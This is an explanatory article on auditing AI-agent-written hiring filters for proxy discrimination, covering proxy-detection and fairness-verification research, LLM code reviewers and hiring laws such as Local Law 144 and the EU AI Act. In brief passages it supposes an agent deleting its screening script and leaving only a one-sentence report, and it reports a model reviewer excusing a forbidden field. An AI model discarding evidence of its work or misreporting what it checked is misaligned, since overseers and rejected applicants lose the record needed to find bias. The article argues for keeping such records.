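Deleting a column may not keep its information out of a model. Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict income from census data without marital status. The algorithm found that the tree used relationship status, which was almost the same information. When they removed that column too and retrained the tree, it contained another fairly strong proxy, a combination of age, sex and investment losses.

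Other proxies needed human judgement. In a model that predicted school grades, little study time was a proxy for alcohol use, but the researchers considered it acceptable because studying clearly affects grades. They were more worried by a model that predicted contraceptive use in Indonesia, where low education was a proxy for religion.

*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, a companion paper by Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017), gives the best argument for looking inside the program. In an invented example, a bank offers loans to people in mostly white postcodes. To hide this, it also makes offers to people who have shown little interest and are unlikely to accept. Loan offers are then unrelated to race, so a count of offers by race shows no disparity. The algorithm would still report the postcode condition, because that condition predicts race and changes decisions.

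The promotion rule in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a US Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven, shows a milder version of the same pattern. Datta and colleagues analysed the rule using the scores of 118 candidates. Its association with minority status was 0.044 overall, 0.051 for the lieutenant branch and 0.060 for the captain branch. With so few candidates, differences this small could easily be due to chance. The figures still give some sense of scale, since the clerk's gap rule scores about the same as one branch of a rule that went to the Supreme Court.

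The companion paper also reproduces a rule that rejects unemployed, unmarried women, taken from a 1992 Japanese credit dataset. A comment in the code describes it as "a quite discriminatory rule". A list of the fields used would have been enough to find this rule, because the code refers to `female` by name. After the researchers removed gender from the data and trained a decision tree on the rest, joblessness had an association with gender of 0.020, compared with 0.005 for the whole tree.

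The researchers also wrote a repair step, which replaces part of the program with a constant and chooses the replacement that lowers accuracy the least. For line 8 of the clerk's script, replacing the gap test with `True` is the same as deleting the rule. But the repair may leave the suspicious condition in place. In one tree, it changed a later condition about education instead, which reduced the influence of the relationship test that had served as a proxy for gender.

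### Cost and weak proxies

The running time depends mainly on how many ways there are to split the program. For some programs, the number of splits grows in proportion to the program's size, but for a sum it doubles with each extra term, because any group of terms could be the proxy. A score with 20 terms has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 such groups. In tests on the census data, the time to analyse a decision tree or a random forest, which combines many trees, grew in proportion to the number of records. The time to analyse a logistic regression, which adds up weighted fields, grew with the square of the number of records.

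The influence calculation compares every person with every other, which is a million pairs for the clerk's file. On a larger file, a random sample of about 18,400 pairs is enough to estimate influence to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

To test the algorithm, Datta and colleagues took a tree that predicted grades and, at random points, inserted a tree that predicted drinking. The algorithm found the inserted tree each time. They had already proved that the algorithm finds every case that meets their definition, so the test mainly shows that they programmed it correctly.

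Because the definition applies to single expressions, the algorithm checks them one at a time and can miss many conditions that each have a weak influence but together have a strong one. It can combine terms within the same sum, but not conditions in different branches. An agent's script with small penalties in many places could therefore disadvantage women considerably without any single expression reaching the thresholds.

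The result also depends on how the program is written. Datta and colleagues prove that a definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can't satisfy four properties they consider natural. Their definition therefore also uses the program's text, so two scripts that keep the same 120 people can get different results. They assume nobody is trying to evade the check, but an agent could still evade it by accident, because it may write the same rule differently each time.

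### Proving fairness for a population

Program verification is the attempt to prove that software meets a stated requirement. *Fairness as a Program Property* (2016) proposes using it to prove that programs are fair. Instead of records of real people, the proposal uses a population model, which gives the probability of each combination of characteristics. A government agency could publish such a model based on census data, and employers would have to check their hiring programs against it.

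FairSquare, the verifier in *Quantifying Program Bias* (2017), checks whether a program treats qualified members of two groups similarly:

```
Pr(accepted | qualified, disadvantaged group)
---------------------------------------------  >  c
Pr(accepted | qualified, other group)
```

The user chooses c, and a value of 0.8 would resemble the four-fifths guideline. FairSquare finds the combinations of inputs that lead to acceptance and adds up their probabilities, like calculating the volume of an irregular shape. It uses a solver for logical formulas to narrow the ratio's possible range until the whole range is above or below c.

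The verifier's result depends heavily on the population model. In tests on 39 problems, every program that FairSquare could settle was fair under a model that treated people's characteristics as unrelated. Many of them, including several decision trees that never read sex, were unfair under models with realistic correlations. The same could happen with the clerk's gap rule. If the model assumed that men and women were equally likely to have long gaps, 71% of each group would pass line 8 and the verifier would prove the rule fair. The proof would be correct for the modelled population but would not apply to the real one.

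FairSquare took 1.8 seconds to prove one small tree, DT4, fair under the simplest model. It did not reach an answer within its 900-second limit for a larger tree, DT44, under a model with correlations. The trees appear to be named for the number of conditions they contain, so FairSquare should easily handle the clerk's four rules.

*Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018) introduced a different verifier, VeriFair, which draws random people from the population model and runs the program on them. Its guarantee is weaker in theory than that of FairSquare, which never gives a wrong answer, because VeriFair has a small chance of giving one. The paper set that chance so low that it had essentially no effect on the results. To study one group, VeriFair generates people and discards those outside the group, so a group that makes up 1% of the population needs about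 100 attempts for each usable person.

Counting who gets through the screen of 40 applicants reveals almost nothing. Either tool could help there because it uses a population model instead of the small file. But somebody has to model the people who apply for that job, and national census data may describe them poorly.

### Regular expressions, libraries and models inside the script

Short scripts suit these methods. The clerk's four rules form only 15 groups, so an auditor could calculate the association and influence of each. Longer programs are harder mainly because of the number of splits, but even a short script can contain lines that are difficult to analyse.

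The tool that Datta and colleagues built works on a simple language with numbers, comparisons, arithmetic and if-then-else choices. Someone would have to translate the clerk's script into this language, which is easy because the script decides on each applicant separately. A script that ranks people and keeps the top 120 is harder to translate, since one applicant's result depends on the others. The auditor could fix the cut-off at the score of the last person selected and analyse the rest of the script.

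The regular expression in line 4 is itself a small program in a different notation. A list of fields shows that line 4 uses names, but not which names it accepts. For the proxy calculation, the auditor can treat the expression as one yes-or-no test and record its result for each applicant. VeriFair could run the expression if the population model included realistic names.

A library call such as `model.fit(X, y)`, which trains a model on past decisions, hides the whole rule. The auditor has to analyse the trained model instead. The proxy tool can do this for decision trees, random forests and linear models, but not for large neural networks.

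The hardest case is a script that asks a language model to judge each application, as the Veterans Affairs script did with contracts. An auditor can treat the model's answer as one expression and test whether that answer is associated with sex and changes decisions. But the analysis can't show what in the application led to the answer.

### Language models as reviewers

A language model can read code that a fixed checker can't interpret, and it has probably learned that career breaks are more common among women. This could make it a useful reviewer, but the evidence is limited.

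The most detailed results come from the review system that Rabbi and colleagues built with GPT-3.5, which checks code against a list of forbidden fields. The figures show the share of programs that their separate execution tests found biased, before and after three rounds of review and repair:

| Attribute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 28.0% | 3.5% |
| Education | 18.1% | 0.9% |
| Marital status | 12.0% | 0.6% |
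| Gender | 4.1% | 0.6% |
| Employment status | 22.2% | 16.6% |

Rabbi and colleagues give two explanations for why bias by employment status survived. The more convincing one is that the reviewer saw the condition and considered it reasonable. The other, that the bias was implicit in the code, is unlikely because their test changes only the employment status field. A program whose answer changes must read that field, so a simple list of the fields it reads would include it. The agent that wrote the forbidden list may also have left employment status off it, since the benchmark's 51 tasks on social benefits name "employee status" as a relevant field.

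If the reviewer excused a forbidden field, a ten-line program would have caught it, because it reports every match whether or not the condition seems reasonable. Models also seem better at listing fields than at recognising bias. The model that listed influential fields for Bui and colleagues was nearly always right, while GPT-3.5-turbo missed most of its own age-biased functions in the study by Huang and colleagues. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it makes sense to have a program list the fields and then to ask the model a narrower question, such as which of them might be related to age or sex.

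Newer models may do better, but Sun and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to judge written reasoning, not code. No known study from 2025 or 2026 has tested how often a model identifies the proxies in a script that, like the clerk's, has no sensitive field. Such a study would also need scripts with harmless criteria, because a model that called every field a proxy would find all the real ones.

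## What must be kept for an audit, and what the law requires

Most checks on the clerk's script need a copy of the script. An agent may delete its copy when the task ends, and the personnel officer, who only wanted a shortlist, is unlikely to notice. If a rejected applicant complains a year later, the company may have only 120 names and a one-sentence work report.

The script may still be in the session log. An agent creates a file by sending its text to the harness, so a complete log contains every version it wrote, including any it deleted. But the company that supplies the agent may store the log and choose how long to keep it.

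### The audit record

| What to keep | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The officer's request, the supplier's standing instructions and the model's name | To work out where a rule such as the 2012 cut-off came from |
| The exact script that produced the shortlist | To read and test the rules that decided these cases, not those in an earlier draft |
| The versions of Python and any libraries | To make sure a rerun treats the data the same way |
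| The input file, unchanged | To run the script again and see whether the same 120 names come out |
| The discarded records, with every rule each one failed | To find out whom the script rejected and why |
| The work report | To compare what the officer read with what the script did |
| Sex, race and age, in a separate file | To compare the groups |

Standing instructions are the ones a supplier gives the model before the officer types anything. If the supplier used them to tell the agent to prefer recent graduates, the supplier would share the blame for line 7.

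The version of a library can change which applicants a script keeps. Before version 2.0, the table library pandas guessed the format of each date separately, unless the script specified one. It now uses the format of the first date in the column. If the first applicant writes 03/14/2015 and a later one writes 25/03/2015, the newer version can't read the second date. A script that turns unreadable dates into blanks and then drops incomplete rows would remove the later applicant, but would have kept them under the older version.

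The rejections are easy to record while the script runs. This code uses the four `rules` from the earlier list of removals, with `rows` still holding all 1,000 applicants:

```
with open("rejected.csv", "w", encoding="utf-8", newline="") as f:
    out = csv.writer(f)
    for number, r in enumerate(rows, start=1):
        for label, test in rules.items():
            if not test(r):
                out.writerow([number, label])
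```

The script writes one line to the log for each rule an applicant fails, for a total of 1,525 lines for 880 people. The number on each line gives the applicant's position in the input file, so the log doesn't have to repeat anyone's name. The company should also store a digital fingerprint of the script and the input file when the script runs.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in California, shows how important such records can be. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications, and more than 15,000 people have joined a claim that its AI features discriminate by age. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two documents that Workday filed on 10 November 2026. In them, Workday argues that there is no evidence its features scored or screened most of these people, and that the applicants' expert didn't analyse age because the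 data disclosed in the case contained no ages. The court hasn't accepted either argument. The first could be checked against a log of which applications each feature processed, and the expert could have analysed age using a separate file of ages.

### Laws that depend on how the tool works

Lawmakers wrote most hiring-software rules for products that a company buys and uses for years. The definitions in those rules determine whether they also cover a script that exists for a minute.

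| Law | Applies from | Main duties on an employer |
|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | July 2023 (enforcement) | Have an independent auditor check the tool before use, and publish the results |
| California employment regulations | October 2025 | Avoid discriminatory effects and keep records for four years |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | January 2026 | Avoid discriminatory effects, don't use zip codes as a proxy, and notify people about the AI |
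| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 2027 (planned) | Give notice and explanations, keep records and offer human review |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties for hiring | December 2027 | Oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs |

Local Law 144 covers a "computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence". According to Gibson Dunn's *10 Ways NYC AI Discrimination Rules May Affect Employers*, the process must also issue a simple output, such as a score or classification, that substantially assists or replaces human discretion. An AI wrote the clerk's script, and the script alone decided against 880 people, so it seems to qualify.

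The city's final rules make this less certain. According to the law firm Littler, they define machine learning and the other techniques as mathematical, computer-based techniques that generate a prediction (an expected outcome) or a classification. A computer must also have chosen at least some of the inputs or their weights in order to improve accuracy. A model did choose the columns in the clerk's script, but it had no measure of accuracy to improve, so the company could argue that the law doesn't apply. Its argument would be much weaker if the agent had trained a statistical model on past hiring decisions.

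The law also requires an audit within the year before an employer uses a tool, and nobody can have audited a script that the agent has just written. To comply, an employer would have to stop the agent before it ran the script, or audit one script and keep using it.

Even a completed audit could miss line 7. According to the legal blog Byte Back, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, which leaves out age. Suppose a script contained only the graduation rule, and the 355 people it kept were 142 of the 400 women and 213 of the 600 men. Both rates would be 35.5%, so the impact ratio for sex would be 1, even though hardly anyone over 40 had got through. The law also sets no minimum ratio, so the company could publish the full script's 0.375 and keep using the script, though other laws might not allow that.

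Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that penalties can reach $1,500 a day for each violation, but that a state comptroller's audit in December 2025 found fault with the city's enforcement.

Illinois's HB 3773 does cover age. It bars employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect on any group the state's Human Rights Act protects, and it singles out one proxy, the zip code. The script doesn't contain zip codes, and the employer could point out that line 9 uses kilometres, but that defence would be weaker if the company calculated `distance_km` from the applicants' zip codes. The general ban on discriminatory effects matters more for the clerk's applicants because it can also cover graduation years and employment gaps.

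Illinois defines AI in nearly the same words as the EU AI Act. Under both, an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as recommendations or decisions. Recital 12, part of the EU Act's explanatory introduction, says the definition shouldn't cover systems "based on the rules defined solely by natural persons". If the personnel officer had written the 15 lines herself, they would be ordinary software and outside the Act. But a model defined these rules, so the exclusion doesn't fit. It wouldn't fit even if the officer read and approved the script, because the model would still have defined the rules.

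This doesn't make the script an AI system. It still has to meet the main definition, and on its own it infers nothing, since line 7 only compares a year with 2012. The better argument that the Act covers the script treats it and the agent as one system. The agent read the file, inferred which columns to use and produced a shortlist, and the script was one step in that process. This argument weakens if the company saves the script and reruns it next year without the model. The same 15 lines could then be part of an AI system the first time and ordinary software the second, although they reject people for the same reasons. The Act's text doesn't settle whether the script is covered.

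If the Act applies, filtering job applications is clearly a high-risk use, because the Act lists it as one. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to December 2027 for hiring systems. In the meantime, older European laws against indirect discrimination apply, whatever software an employer uses.

### Laws that depend on what the tool does

California's employment regulations avoid most of these puzzles. They cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or helps a person make one, whether or not it uses AI. Data Protection Report (2025), a legal blog, gives the example of a program that identifies applicants without a bachelor's degree for a person to review. The clerk's script goes further than that, so the regulations almost certainly cover it. They exempt spreadsheets, calculators and databases, but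 only if these don't make the decision. If an officer applied the same cut-offs with a spreadsheet filter, the filter could therefore be covered too.

The regulations prohibit discrimination through a proxy, which they define as something "closely correlated" with a protected characteristic. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) note in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that an earlier draft required only a correlation, and that the final text doesn't define "closely". Graduation year would probably qualify as a proxy for age. A court could reasonably decide either way on the gap rule in line 8, whose correlation with sex among the clerk's applicants is about 0.38, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The applicants wouldn't need the rule to count as a proxy, because the regulations also cover adverse impact, meaning a "substantial disparity" in selection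 rates. Line 8 passes 50% of the women and 85% of the men.

The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) confirms that employers must keep records, including data from automated systems, for at least four years. The rule also covers applications and "selection criteria". It doesn't name source code, but the script is the only accurate statement of the clerk's criteria, and an employer that let the agent delete it would find it hard to show that it had kept them. The input file and the shortlist would count as data used in the screening and data that resulted from it, but the rule doesn't mention library versions.

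The employer is responsible for keeping the data. According to Waddell and colleagues, the final regulations dropped a requirement that anyone who sells or provides such a system also keep data. If the only copy of the script is in the supplier's log, the employer must obtain it before the supplier deletes it.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act, also defines the technology it covers broadly. The definition includes technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output, such as a classification or ranking, that people use "to make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains that the law's duties apply when an automated tool materially influences a consequential decision,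 and the clerk's script determined the rejections.

The start date isn't certain. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says it depends on the state's attorney general completing the necessary rules by 1 January 2027, and Davis Wright Tremaine warns that a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI could delay it.

The law focuses on individuals. Particle.news' *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law and Replaces 2024 Rules* lists three years of records and a plain-language explanation among the duties. An explanation could expose line 4 quickly, because the company would have to tell O'Neill that it rejected him only because his name has an apostrophe. It would do less to expose line 8, because each woman rejected by that rule would learn that her gap was too long, which may sound reasonable, but not that half the women in the file failed the same rule.

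None of this would help the people whose comments an agent deletes from a news site. Colorado's law concerns consequential decisions, and its definition leaves out spam filtering. California's regulations apply only to employment.

### Who answers for a rule nobody chose

The employer is the first party responsible for a biased filter, because disparate-impact law applies even to a rule that nobody at the company chose. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since 1 October 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims.

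*Mobley* tests whether the supplier can also be held responsible. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's tools turned him down for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026). Workday denies discriminating and calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that each customer switches on and configures the features, and that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject.

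The applicants reply that the tools applied the same screening logic across employers, according to lawyers on Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. They have asked the court to let them sue on behalf of possibly millions of people. Workday wants the judge to refuse, and to break up the age claim that 15,000 people have already joined. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. In June 2026 she let claims under California law go ahead even for applicants who lived and applied elsewhere. According to Duane Morris, they had alleged that the scoring and rejections came from Workday's operations in California.

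California law can make a supplier directly liable if it acts as the employer's agent, meaning a person or company that acts for another, not an AI system. Waddell and colleagues note that the new regulations limit the term to those who carry out a function that employers traditionally perform themselves. A firm that sold a recruitment assistant to sift applications might well qualify. The developer of a general-purpose AI agent is less exposed, because it offered no hiring product and the officer decided to use it as one. Under the EU AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's duties.

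Generated scripts would also make a group lawsuit harder to bring. Two employers that sent the same agent the same request could get different rules, so their rejected applicants might have little in common. Workday already argues that its features differ from customer to customer, and scripts written separately for each vacancy vary much more. To connect the cases, applicants would have to show that the model tends to write the same rule, which would mean collecting scripts that many employers hadn't kept.

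Contracts can shift the cost between the companies, within limits. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that Colorado's law voids clauses that make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of such technology. Shortly before the bill passed, BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, wrote that it would create no new grounds for private lawsuits but would clarify how to divide fault in existing kinds of discrimination case.

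It would be sensible to divide responsibility according to what each party controls. The employer had the applications and the chance to check the result. A supplier controls its standing instructions and whether its product keeps a log. The developer knows the least about any one vacancy, but only it can change what the model tends to write. If the developer knew that its model often wrote code that filtered applicants by graduation year and told no one, it would be hard to call it blameless, even if no current law clearly made it liable.

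### The federal retreat

A rule that nobody chose is hard to treat as direct discrimination, so applicants will usually have to rely on disparate impact law, which the US government has been abandoning. An executive order in April 2025 told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. The EEOC's plan to withdraw its guidelines and the Justice Department's opinion of June 2026 go further. This retreat matters more for generated filters than for a rule like the one the EEOC alleged at iTutorGroup, which used age and sex openly.

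The order binds agencies, not private applicants, and those in *Mobley* are still relying on disparate impact. The judge has allowed them to bring such claims under the federal age discrimination act. Morse (2026), in *Workday Can't Get Quick Appeal In AI Bias Suit*, reports that in July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately. Two federal appeals courts, in Chicago and Atlanta, have held that the act doesn't give job applicants a disparate-impact claim. An applicant whom line 7 rejected in San Francisco may therefore have a federal claim that she wouldn't have in Chicago, though Illinois law could help her there.

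A private lawsuit depends on someone suspecting that something is wrong. There have been few over AI hiring tools, and experts cited in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* think many applicants may not know that employers use them. Suspicion is even less likely when the script disappears after a minute. A government agency can investigate without waiting for a well-informed victim, so its withdrawal leaves a gap that states will find hard to fill. Skadden notes that the US attorney general has also been instructed to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

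### How much to ask of a 15-line script

Broad duties make sense because the harm doesn't depend on how advanced the program is. The clerk's script has none of the complexity that worries people about AI, but it turned away 880 applicants. A law limited to machine learning could exempt that script while covering a carefully tested model. An employer could also escape such a law by telling the agent to write plain if-statements.

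Businesses object that broad definitions cover ordinary software. California has separate privacy rules on automated decisions, which National Law Review says take effect on 1 January 2027. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B* records a complaint that these rules would still cover "common, decades-old, business tools", including hiring platforms and inventory systems. The agency disagreed. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* had expressly included spreadsheet formulas that determine which employees to dismiss. The final definition covers technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to Joglekar, Mushahwar and Wagner (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making Under the Microscope*.

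The complaint has some merit. Waddell and colleagues point out that California's employment regulations, read literally, would cover even a fixed questionnaire if it were on a computer. Data Protection Report suggests that smaller organisations may find that compliance and storage cost more than automated screening is worth. If they went back to reading applications by hand, anyone who suspected bias would have much less to examine. Keeping the details of 880 rejected people for four years also creates a privacy risk, so the company would have to restrict who can open the file.

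These objections apply more to audits than to records. An independent audit of a screen with 40 applicants would cost far more than the screen did, and its impact ratios would mean almost nothing. A rejection log takes only a few lines of code, which an agent can add to every filter it writes. A script that sorts a stock list doesn't need a log and can be deleted without harm, but one that decides who gets an interview should leave a record, even if it is only 15 lines long. The company could set this up once, with a standing instruction to the agent and a folder the agent can't delete from.

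Employers have a further reason to use the record under California's regulations, which make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant to a claim or defence. How recent the testing was and what the employer did about the results are also relevant. The clerk's employer could have tested its rules in a few minutes by removing one at a time and comparing the shortlists. Doing this before inviting anyone to interview would have let it change the rules in time, and a court could take into account that it never ran the test, if that was the case.
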